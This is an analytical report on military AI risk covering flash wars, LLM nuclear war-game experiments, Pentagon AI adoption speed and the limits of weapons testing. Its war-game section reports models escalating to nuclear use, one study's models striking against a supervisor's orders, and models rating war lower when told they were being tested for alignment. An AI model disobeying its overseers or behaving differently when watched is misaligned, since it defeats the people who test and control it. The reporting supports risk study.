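In a hypothetical case, two navies are in a narrow strait, both with their defences in automatic mode. A surveillance drone strays off course, and one ship's system misclassifies it as an incoming missile and shoots it down. The other fleet's system detects the launch, treats it as the start of an attack and fires at the ship, whose system fires back. Both systems follow their rules after the first misclassification, and hundreds of sailors die within a minute, before the commanders know why the drone was there.

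Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the flash crashes that trading algorithms have caused in financial markets. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to suspend trading during a crash, but Scharre told Rodriguez that there is "no good way to do that in warfare". Eckersley considered such accidental fighting the greatest danger of military AI, and thought it could begin with failures in target selection, fire control or the response to incoming aircraft.

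This can happen only when both sides have armed systems in contact and switched to automatic, which limits the risk for now. Manson reports that automatic target recognition has not been successful on American drones. A repurposed Maven algorithm could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but fitting the software to many kinds of drone proved difficult. This is most likely to change in the western Pacific. Some of Manson's sources argue that forces could accept more errors there, since commercial ships would have had time to leave and anything still inside a declared area would count as hostile. A ship that had not received the warning to leave would be in great danger.

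### War games with language models

Software can also contribute to escalation more slowly, by advising people. Researchers have tested this by having language models play national leaders. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) describes an early experiment with five models, all of which escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2025 experiment with twelve newer models produced similar results, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

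In the experiment that attracted the most attention, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 crises (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war.

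Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Payne gives a higher figure of 95% in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), presumably counting every game in which at least one side used them. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after nuclear threats and attacks. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

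Part of the escalation in these results was built into the rules. To imitate the confusion of war, Payne gave every nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which always made the action one to three steps more severe. The online critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 such accidents, two of which produced full nuclear wars, out of three in total. This is a fair objection to any headline about models choosing all-out war, since they did so deliberately only once. It is a weaker objection to the other findings. In one of the two accidental cases, GPT-5.2 had already chosen an expanded nuclear campaign before the accident turned it into full nuclear war.

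Models were more restrained in a much larger experiment. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and asked each question five times. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who asked only once could not tell whether the model would give the same answer again.

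The design of the two experiments may explain much of the difference. Payne's models played an opponent over many turns and could win or lose, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked single multiple-choice questions. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found a similar contrast within their own games. AI players that set their own goals in a border dispute found ways out of the crisis, even when one side had received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson infer that escalation may come from the game's objectives rather than the models, but they stress that they ran too few games to settle the question.

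If they are right, that is only partly reassuring. A military staff asks software how to achieve the commander's goals, often by a deadline, rather than letting it set its own. That is closer to the games that went nuclear than to the ones that ended peacefully.

The results are also a poor basis for choosing a safer model. In Payne's open-ended games, Claude escalated relentlessly and GPT-5.2 was so passive that it lost every time. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports nearly the reverse for related models in a different game, where GPT-5 was highly prone to conflict and Claude's Sonnet was strongly cooperative. The different versions may explain some of the contrast, but it would be rash to assume that a model's behavior in one game will carry over to another, let alone to a real crisis.

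Tests may not even reveal how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was about 21. When Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to about 7, and every model's score went down. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models without that sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 once it was added. The scenarios were crude, with each factor described only as "low" or "high", so the scores are weak evidence about any actual war. Still, the drop is a reason to suspect that experiments resembling safety tests understate how readily a model would recommend force in actual use.

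The largest gap in this research is that no experiment had an officer decide whether to follow a model's recommendation. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists. Jensen and colleagues also did not collect human answers to their scenarios, so it is unknown whether the models were more aggressive than the people they would advise. An earlier simulation of a US-China crisis, which Payne cites, did make that comparison and found the models significantly more aggressive than national-security experts.

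## How quickly militaries put AI into use

Military AI cannot cause a disaster until an army uses it. If armed forces need ten years to field what companies release in months, civilian AI has a long head start and may cause the first disaster even if military systems are far more dangerous. The American record supports this argument for ships, aircraft and missiles, but much less for software, and the war in Ukraine gives it almost no support.

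### From requirement to first delivery

A major US weapon passes through many offices before a soldier uses it. *Move Fast and Scale*, by former deputy secretary of defense Hicks and her speechwriter Sherman, describes the early steps. A regional command states a need, and the Joint Staff and one of the military services each confirm it as a formal requirement. Officials then seek money through a cycle of planning, budgeting and congressional approval that normally takes two years. After that, engineers develop the weapon to meet the requirement, the service checks that the factory is ready and tests the weapon in realistic conditions, and senior officials decide whether to start full-rate production. The programme reaches "initial operational capability" once some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it.

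The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The 43 major programmes that had reached initial capability took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 that had not yet reached it were expected to take 149 months on average. GAO expects the average to rise further, because several programmes have postponed steps such as operational testing without moving their delivery dates.

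The Pentagon has a faster route for some programmes, the "middle tier of acquisition", which should take no more than five years. Between 2018 and 2025, however, 18 of the 40 programmes that took this route started with immature technology, and many could not get it working in time. The F-15EX fighter reached full-rate production within five years because it started with mature technology. The Pentagon also buys most of its AI this way, choosing technology that already works.

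The 11-year average is therefore a poor guide to when a new targeting model will reach a headquarters. It covers submarines, bombers and satellites, whose makers have to design and build new hardware.

### What Replicator promised and delivered

Small drones should be quicker to field than submarines, and the Replicator programme tested how much quicker. In August 2023 Hicks, then still in office, promised that thousands of autonomous systems, each cheap enough for commanders to risk losing, would be fielded within two years. By the deadline the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). The exact number remains secret. Officials defending the programme told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract.

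Hicks and Sherman say Replicator saved time in confirming requirements and choosing systems, which usually takes one to two years because each office waits for the previous one to sign a memo. Instead, the offices met on a secure call and confirmed a requirement together, and Hicks approved the first group of systems before Christmas 2023, less than four months after the programme's launch. The programme also favoured existing products, such as the Switchblade 600, a small drone that circles until its operator sends it into a target. Funding was harder to speed up, because since 2011 the Pentagon had operated for nearly five years in total under stopgap budgets, which largely freeze spending at its existing level.

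Hicks and Sherman are judging their own work, but the outcome supports a middle position. Replicator missed its target badly, so forecasters should discount official promises about numbers. Yet it put hundreds of drones into service in two years, while an average major programme would have taken eleven years to deliver anything.

Deliveries have since grown. In 2026 the Pentagon sent US Central Command more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). Production is still a limit. A parts shortage delayed deliveries from the eleven winners of the first round of Drone Dominance, a series of competitions through which the Pentagon buys small attack drones, as Roblin reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet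 1 Winners* (2026). The Pentagon still planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the second round's winners, according to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026). These figures don't show how many of the drones use AI to find or choose a target, and a drone that a pilot steers by camera doesn't add to the risk from military AI.

### How Maven spread

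Maven runs on computers that headquarters already have and uses data from existing sensors, so adding a user mostly means adding a licence and an account.

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five major commands (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). A year later the system had more than 20,000 users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference that it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 that September, after the war with Iran (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The number of users therefore grew fivefold in the 16 months from May 2025, doubling about every seven months. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*,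 2026).

The number of users overstates the growth in targeting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told the same conference that his work was shifting from tactical uses to supplies and logistics, and tracking spare parts on Maven does not risk a strike on the wrong building. But with more users, more headquarters could plan strikes with the software as soon as a war began, without waiting for a new programme.

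Funding and formal approval for Maven followed its widespread use. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the most it can spend under its Maven contract to more than $1 billion. In March 2026, with the Iran war under way, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the system a "programme of record" by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. This means a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget, and so a long-term commitment. Maven already had tens of thousands of users and had helped to strike thousands of targets before it received this status, whereas a frigate needs formal approval before anyone builds it. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, according to CSIS.

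Maven is limited evidence that militaries adopt AI quickly. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, seven years before the contract that spread the software widely. Counted from its founding, Maven was not dramatically faster than an average weapon. But a new model can now reach the same users through the same platform without another seven-year wait.

Second, software can take as long to deliver as a ship when the Pentagon commissions it from scratch. A new control system for the GPS satellites had taken more than 13 years and $7 billion by late 2025, when the Air Force's head of acquisition recommended cancelling it. GAO had earlier criticised its developers for not acting on feedback from users. Software seems to arrive faster when the military adapts a product that already works, as it did with Palantir's platform.

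Secrecy also delays military software. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said putting a model on classified systems takes far more work than putting it on a public cloud. Mazol said the department cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data, and he called the shortage of secure computing power one of its biggest challenges.

### The orders of 2026

In 2026 the US government tried to remove many of the remaining delays. Hegseth wrote in his January AI strategy for the Pentagon that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", and he set a target of giving the armed forces new commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

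In June President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave similar orders to all the national security agencies. It ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and gave agencies 90 days to plan for more computing power. They had 120 days to begin sharing data and models with one another and to change their purchasing rules so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers.

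Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed first. This describes the emphasis fairly, although Trump also told agencies to test their AI and make sure they can control it. The deadlines support this interpretation. Standard methods for testing AI were due for review on the same day as the faster purchasing rules, so agencies did not have to wait for the methods before buying more quickly.

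Hegseth's counter-drone directive, signed in September and released on 2 October, deals with smaller obstacles. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must now treat any delay in handling a counter-drone request as an operational risk. Software needs a security approval called an "authority to operate" before it can run on a military network, and Hegseth wants a single process that grants it in days or weeks instead of months. The faster process is only for systems that have passed their tests, so its safety depends on how good the tests are, and Hegseth has cut the Pentagon's testing office. The directive covers bases and critical infrastructure inside the United States, where counter-drone systems may have to operate near civilian aircraft, so a misidentification could kill civilians even in peacetime.

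The largest plan is for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. It would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. An internal memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), sets these deadlines:

- By 4 December, planners send guidance to the armed forces and tell the services to create careers in robotics.
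- By 31 December, they consult Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment.
- By 7 January 2027, the Pentagon sends Trump its choice of commander.
- By 1 October 2027, the command reaches initial operational capability.

Congress must pass a law to create a new command of this kind. If it does not, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

Replicator is a reason not to treat these deadlines as forecasts. The measures of 2026 will probably speed up decision-support systems more than drones. Waiting for permission is a large part of what delays software, and officials can grant permission faster if their superiors insist. Drones also need motors and batteries, which have to be manufactured however much superiors insist.

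### Ukraine and other armies at war

War has led the United States to override its usual procurement process before. During the Iraq war, Defense Secretary Robert Gates pushed through tens of thousands of mine-resistant vehicles, although, by his own account, no senior official supported the plan. Hicks and Sherman report that casualties among troops riding in them were about 75% lower than in the Humvees they had used before. Moving quickly saved lives, but the Pentagon used only proven technology for the vehicles. AI, unlike a steel hull, often behaves differently when the enemy changes tactics.

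Ukraine has been under this kind of pressure for years, and its drone software has changed in response. Russian jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often just before impact, so developers wrote software that tracks a target the pilot has already selected and steers the drone the rest of the way. Because the pilot still chooses the target, such a drone is a semi-autonomous weapon. If the link is lost before the pilot has selected a target, the obvious next step is to let the software choose one, which would make the drone an autonomous weapon.

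Some units are already close to that step. One user told Vasyl Martyshchenko of Radio Svoboda that the AI can spot a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it before the person can see it. The report's headline makes a stronger claim, roughly "Found it, struck it, and now without an operator".

Battlefield technology in Ukraine changes every few months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*, and the country's military says it will have to innovate even faster in 2027. If "every few months" means every four, the technology would change 33 times during an average American weapons programme. Software makes this pace possible because units can load new versions onto drones they already have. Each version can fix a known fault or introduce a new one, and with so little time between versions, soldiers will discover some of the new faults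 in combat.

The number of drones has grown just as quickly. Observers quoted by the Congressional Research Service estimated that Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month early in the war. *Pentagon’un 1,1 milyar dolarlık dron hesabı tutmadı* (Oral, 2026), a Turkish newspaper article, puts Ukraine's production for 2026 at 6 to 7 million small piloted drones, or more than 500,000 a month. Drone Dominance, by contrast, was on course for 200,000 orders by February 2027. Most of Ukraine's drones probably still depend on a pilot, but an army with so many drones can install new targeting software on a very large number of them within weeks.

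Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. Russia began developing such technology in 2023, and some of its designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Software may not have chosen the targets in Kyiv, because autonomous guidance can mean only navigating without satellites. Even so, Russia went from first development to use against a capital city in three years, far faster than the American average.

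Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warns that AI may take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026). As a wartime leader, he has reasons to make such a warning dramatic. Still, Scharre expected in late 2025 that machine-speed warfare was decades away, and that now looks too long for small drones, though it may hold for whole armies.

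American procurement rules bind only the United States, but the prediction is about the first disaster anywhere. This weakens the argument that militaries adopt AI slowly more than anything in the US record does. The prediction depends on how soon the fastest armies field dangerous systems, which an average across all armies would hide. If the United States delayed every AI weapon until 2035, the first military disaster could still come from Russia, Ukraine or any other country at war.

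### The civilian head start

A software company can release a new model to the public as soon as it considers the model ready, without waiting for a military command to validate a requirement or a legislature to approve the funding. GAO studied leading companies that make complex products and found that they start with a basic version that customers find useful, then improve it in repeated cycles. Ukraine's drone makers work in much the same way, except that an enemy is trying to defeat each version.

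The US military gets the same models later than the public does. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, and Palantir announced 20 months later, in November 2024, that it would bring Claude to classified networks. ChatGPT has been public since November 2022 but reached GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, only in August 2026, together with xAI's Grok. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, calls the step "long-anticipated". In NSPM-11, Trump acknowledged that the public had access to more capable models than national security staff did.

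Once a model is available inside the military, however, it can spread as fast as a consumer product. GenAI.mil had 80,000 users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million daily users six months later, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). The definition of military AI covers an officer's use of it for advice on a strike, but not its use for drafting routine emails.

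For language models, the civilian head start looks like one to four years, and the Pentagon is trying to reduce it to a month. The head start is probably shorter for uses that could kill 100 people at once. A chatbot can reach millions of people quickly, but a company that wants AI to drive buses or switch power lines needs equipment, customers willing to trust the AI and often a regulator's permission. The military is ahead in some uses, such as finding missile launchers in satellite images, which few civilian organisations need to do.

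### What a delay changes

Suppose that military and civilian AI, once in service, each have a 4% chance per year of causing a serious disaster. If both enter service today, they are equally likely to cause the first one. If military AI enters service four years later, there is a 15% chance that civilian AI has already caused a disaster. Otherwise the two are again equally likely to be first, so the chance that military AI is first falls from 50% to about 42%. A delay of 11 years would lower it to about 32%.

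A civilian head start matters more when the yearly risk of disaster is higher. If each sector had a 20% chance of a disaster per year, a four-year delay in military adoption would reduce the military's chance of having the first one to about 20%. The argument from slow procurement is therefore much stronger for someone who expects a civilian disaster soon than for someone who thinks both kinds are rare.

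In all these examples, the yearly risk of the military system stays the same after it enters service. A delay makes a system safer only if somebody uses the time to find and repair its faults. Much of the time in American procurement goes to other things, such as waiting for a budget or for another office to sign a memo. Conditions also change during a delay, so a classifier trained on last year's trucks may perform worse by the time a unit receives it.

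Slow approval can make a deployed system more dangerous. If engineers learn that a classifier mistakes ambulances for rocket launchers, but the corrected version needs six months of approvals, units may keep using the faulty one in the meantime. The process that Hegseth wants for counter-drone software could deliver such a repair within days, though it could also introduce a new fault just as quickly.

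## What weapons testing catches and what it misses

In the United States, testers are responsible for finding a weapon's faults before it reaches the troops. They are good at finding faults that appear often in conditions they can stage. A serious AI disaster is more likely to come from a rare fault, or from conditions an enemy has chosen.

### The steps before fielding

Take a drone with a classifier that recognises missile launchers. The main rules for testing it are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons however the Pentagon buys them. The drone has to pass these steps:

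1. **Verification and validation.** Engineers verify that the software meets its specification, for instance by running the classifier on stored images. They validate it by asking whether a drone that met the specification would do what its users need. They also try to break into the software.
2. **Developmental testing.** Testers fly the drone in controlled conditions, and its makers fix what fails.
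3. **Operational testing.** Ordinary troops use the drone in conditions as close to combat as possible, against people playing an enemy who adapts. For major programmes, and others on an oversight list, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plan and judges the results. This official reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, so the people buying the weapon do not grade it.
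4. **Legal review.** Military lawyers check that the weapon and its intended use are consistent with the law of war. They do so again if the Pentagon modifies the weapon.

Certain autonomous weapons also need senior review, a separate approval by high officials.

Legal review is a weak check on AI errors. Lawyers ask whether the law bans the weapon outright, and whether troops can aim it at a military target. A drone that mistakes one truck in a hundred for a launcher can pass, because no treaty sets a maximum error rate.

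The directive sets no numerical limit on unintended attacks either. Its goal is to reduce them to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and officials decide what is acceptable. It does define failure broadly, to include the effects of human error, jamming and decoys, so a maker cannot excuse a bad result by blaming the operator or the enemy.

### Software that advises, and software that changes

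The directive applies only to weapons, so it probably doesn't cover Maven, which proposes targets but doesn't fire at them. It applies to a classifier in a drone's targeting system but probably not to the same classifier in a headquarters, even though the classifier could mislabel the same bus in either place.

Some rules do apply to decision-support software. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for testing throughout a system's life, and the testing office can put software on its oversight list. But the principles are less specific than the directive, which spells out what testers must do. The legal check also differs, because lawyers review particular strikes, if they have time, rather than the software that suggested them. A realistic test of Maven would have to include tired staff reviewing hundreds of proposed targets, because the share of errors they miss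 matters as much as the classifier's accuracy.

The directive also covers updates to weapons. After the first operational test, engineers must use automated tests and simulation where they can to show that a change has not weakened "critical safety features". If an update adds a new operating state, such as a mode in which the drone continues its attack after losing radio contact, testers must study the drone's behaviour in that state. Changes to how the drone switches between states may require another operational test of the whole system.

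A retrained classifier fits this scheme badly. The drone has the same modes and moves between them as before, but it may now label ambulances differently. An automated check against old images would catch this only if the images included ambulances. The testing office also decides how much data to collect after a system enters service and when to order many of the extra tests, so the protection depends on the office having enough staff to notice when an update matters.

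### Why commanders want weapons that work

One argument for expecting military AI to be safer is that its users are at risk when it fails. A commander whose weapons fail may lose the battle, and a weapon that attacks the wrong target may kill the commander's own troops. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, has long argued that armed forces therefore have strong reasons not to field weapons they cannot control or rely on. Scharre accepts much of this in his article on the AI arms race.

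Armed forces also have institutions that require weapons to pass tests. Congress created the Pentagon's testing office in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed in tests. The gun is a good precedent for AI because it used radar and a computer to find and aim at aircraft. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in 1985 after further tests. Few civilian AI products have to pass a comparable test by an office independent of both maker and buyer, though the requirements for aircraft and medical devices come close.

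This argument is strong for weapons that jam, crash or hit friendly troops, but weaker for weapons that harm civilians. Suppose a classifier finds nine out of ten rocket launchers and occasionally mistakes a bus for one. A commander under rocket fire may consider it an excellent system, because the launchers it misses kill the commander's own troops, while strikes on misidentified buses kill other people. Commanders have legal, moral and political reasons to avoid hitting the bus, but these are separate from the incentive Horowitz describes. That incentive also weakens in a desperate war, when an unreliable weapon today may be worth more than a reliable one next year.

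Institutions can also be too lenient when they test their own weapons. The Army wanted a reliable armoured vehicle, but it also wanted the Bradley. According to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the Washington watchdog group POGO, Congress strengthened the testing law in 1986 because tests of whether the Bradley could survive enemy fire had been unrealistic.

### What a clean test record proves

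Even an honest test with no failures leaves room for a surprising number of failures in use. Let *p* be the chance that a weapon fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

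Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or ten failures in 1,000 uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the trials cannot show that. A single failure in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The table applies the rule to 12,000 uses, roughly the number of strikes in the first weeks of the Iran war.

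| Clean trials | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures in 12,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,200 |
| 300 | 1% | 120 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12 |
| 36,000 | 0.008% | 1 |

Nobody test-fires an expensive missile 3,000 times, and 20 shots without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 14% at 95% confidence. Testers also have other evidence, because they understand the physics of a rocket motor and can test its parts separately. Engineers understand much less about why a neural network labels one truck correctly and the next one wrongly, so they depend more on the number of tests they can run.

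A computer can run a classifier on 10,000 images overnight, but similar images provide less evidence than independent ones. If all 10,000 results were independent and correct, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.03%. Suppose instead that the images come from 20 flights, with 500 from each. Images from one flight share the same light, terrain and trucks, so the classifier tends to get them right or wrong together. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between results from the same flight, the standard correction divides the sample by 1 + 499 × 0.2, or about 101. The 10,000 images are then equivalent to about 99 independent trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 3% even if every result were correct. Adding images from new flights would lower that limit far more than adding images from the same 20.

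The rule is equally demanding for civilian AI. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they were as safe as American drivers. A company can eventually drive those miles, but an army cannot collect 36,000 realistic trials of its wartime targeting without fighting a war.

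### An opponent looks for the worst case

The rule of three also assumes that future uses will resemble the trials, and an enemy who adapts can make sure that they don't.

Suppose a classifier works perfectly except on trucks carrying water tanks, which it always labels as missile launchers. One truck in a hundred in the test area carries a tank. There is a 5% chance that none appears in 300 trials. If that happens, the classifier makes no errors, and testers correctly conclude that its failure rate is no more than about 1%. Then the enemy notices that water trucks are being targeted and puts tanks on half the trucks in the area to protect its launchers. The failure rate rises from 1% to 50%, although the classifier has not changed.

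The testers measured average performance on the trucks they happened to meet, but the enemy can make the weapon's weakest case common. Ten times as many trials would probably have revealed the weakness with water tanks, but could still have missed a rarer one. The average is a poor measure of how easily the enemy can find and exploit a weakness, which is what matters in a long war.

Testers can respond with a "red team" that acts like the enemy and deliberately hunts for weaknesses. It will usually find more of them in 300 trials than random testing would. This makes the weapon safer, but the trials are no longer a random sample, so testers cannot use them to calculate a failure rate. The directive sensibly calls for both realistic conditions and adaptive adversaries, but the results of the two kinds of test should not be combined into one figure.

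Engineers often respond to a new enemy trick with a software update. Strictly speaking, testing must then start again, because 300 clean trials of last month's classifier are evidence only about that version. If the engineers changed only the response to water tanks, much of the old evidence still applies. If they retrained the whole model overnight, as Maven's suppliers did during the war in Ukraine, it is much harder to know how much of the evidence still applies. The directive requires testers to confirm that autonomous weapons can be reprogrammed quickly. This is a safety feature because it allows quick repairs, but it also means that the version used in combat may not be the one that passed testing.

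### Failures at sea and in the air

Reuters reported in August 2025 on accidents in American tests of drone boats. In July, a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials were working on its software, a second drone boat ran into its side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. A few weeks earlier, an autonomous boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. People familiar with the tests blamed both software and human error, including faulty communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

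In November The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen boats using software from the defence company Anduril had rejected their commands and stopped during a Navy exercise in May. Stopping was the intended fail-safe. It may be the right response for one boat in open water, but a dozen motionless boats in the middle of an exercise were a hazard to every other vessel. Sailors warned that somebody could die. The newspaper also reported that a test of Anduril's counter-drone interceptor in August had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril replied that it tests aggressively and expects failures.

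Anduril has a point, since a crash in a test is far better than one in a war. These failures show that testing works, and the Navy learned two things from them that it would not have learned by testing each component separately. Software from two companies can fail at the point where it connects, and a response that is safe for one boat can become dangerous when many boats do it together.

Anyone watching a test can see that a boat has stalled, but testers can't tell that a distant truck has been mislabeled unless they already know what it is. None of the reported failures involved a weapon choosing the wrong target. This is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because they are the ones testers would most easily overlook.

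### The office that checks the tests

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the testing office, which he said performed redundant work and slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year. He may also have been reacting to the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, Trump's missile-defence project. Sources cited in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) said those plans were part of what prompted the decision.

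GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. A letter to Hegseth from two Democrats in Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), also draws on GAO but gives the starting figure as 126. By either count, the office had still lost about half its posts or more after the partial recovery. The recovery was uneven across teams. The land warfare team had 5 of its original 19 posts and the air warfare team had 6 of 14, while the cyber team was back to 9 of 10.

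The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 to 173, although staff cuts were not the only cause. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Hegseth also ended the office's support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. According to the letter, staff then went about two months without access to it.

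The gap in oversight of fast-track programmes may matter more for AI than the lost posts do. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on the Pentagon's five-year "middle tier" route. GAO raised the concern that the armed services might be using this route and other rapid projects to avoid operational testing. The directive requires testing of autonomous weapons on every route, but each service largely checks its own work when the office isn't overseeing it.

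Terrill (2026) also reported, in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, that the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026. Outside forecasters can no longer use them to learn which weapons failed their tests.

Congress has objected repeatedly, with little effect so far. The defence policy act for 2026 directed the Pentagon to request enough money for its testing office to do its legal duties. According to Capaccio's *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth*, the spending agreement for that year provided $336 million for testing, about $18 million more than the White House had requested, and gave Hegseth two months to explain the cuts. The Pentagon had still provided no justification by May 2026, according to the letter.

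The Pentagon proposed cutting the office's 2027 budget by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A draft spending bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would provide $127 million. If that covers the same activities as the $336 million, the House would accept most of the cut. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still preparing its draft in mid-November.

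The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence policy bill would give the office the added job of checking that autonomous weapons and military AI work against adaptive adversaries. It would also create a database of failures and near misses. The database could be the most useful reform for estimating risk, because near misses are much more common than disasters and would reveal a high failure rate sooner. But POGO reported in September that the Senate had voted against taking up the bill, and negotiators still had to reconcile the committee's text with the House version.

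The same Senate bill might also weaken independent testing. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, it would make the commander of a proposed robotics command the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. The commander would then be responsible both for getting drones into service quickly and for overseeing tests that could delay them.

### Military and civilian risk after testing

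Testing probably makes American weapons safer, especially by catching mechanical faults and software errors that appear in ordinary use. To judge whether it makes military AI safer than civilian AI, a forecaster needs the hazard rate (the expected number of disasters per year) and the share of those disasters that testing can help prevent.

Suppose that without testing, military AI would have twice the hazard rate of civilian AI, with 70% of the military hazard coming from decision-support software and 30% from weapons under the directive. If testing removes half the hazard from the weapons and none from the software, the total falls by 15%, and military AI is still 1.7 times as hazardous as civilian AI. Even perfect testing of the weapons would leave it 1.4 times as hazardous. These figures are invented, but testing will leave most of the hazard in place whenever most of it comes from software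 that the strictest tests do not cover. Testing matters more if the first military disaster is likely to come from an autonomous weapon.

On present evidence, testing justifies a somewhat lower estimate of the military hazard rate, but not one below the civilian rate. The estimate should fall least for a long war against a capable enemy, and less in a forecast about the whole world than in one about American forces.

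## Rules that require human judgment over the use of force

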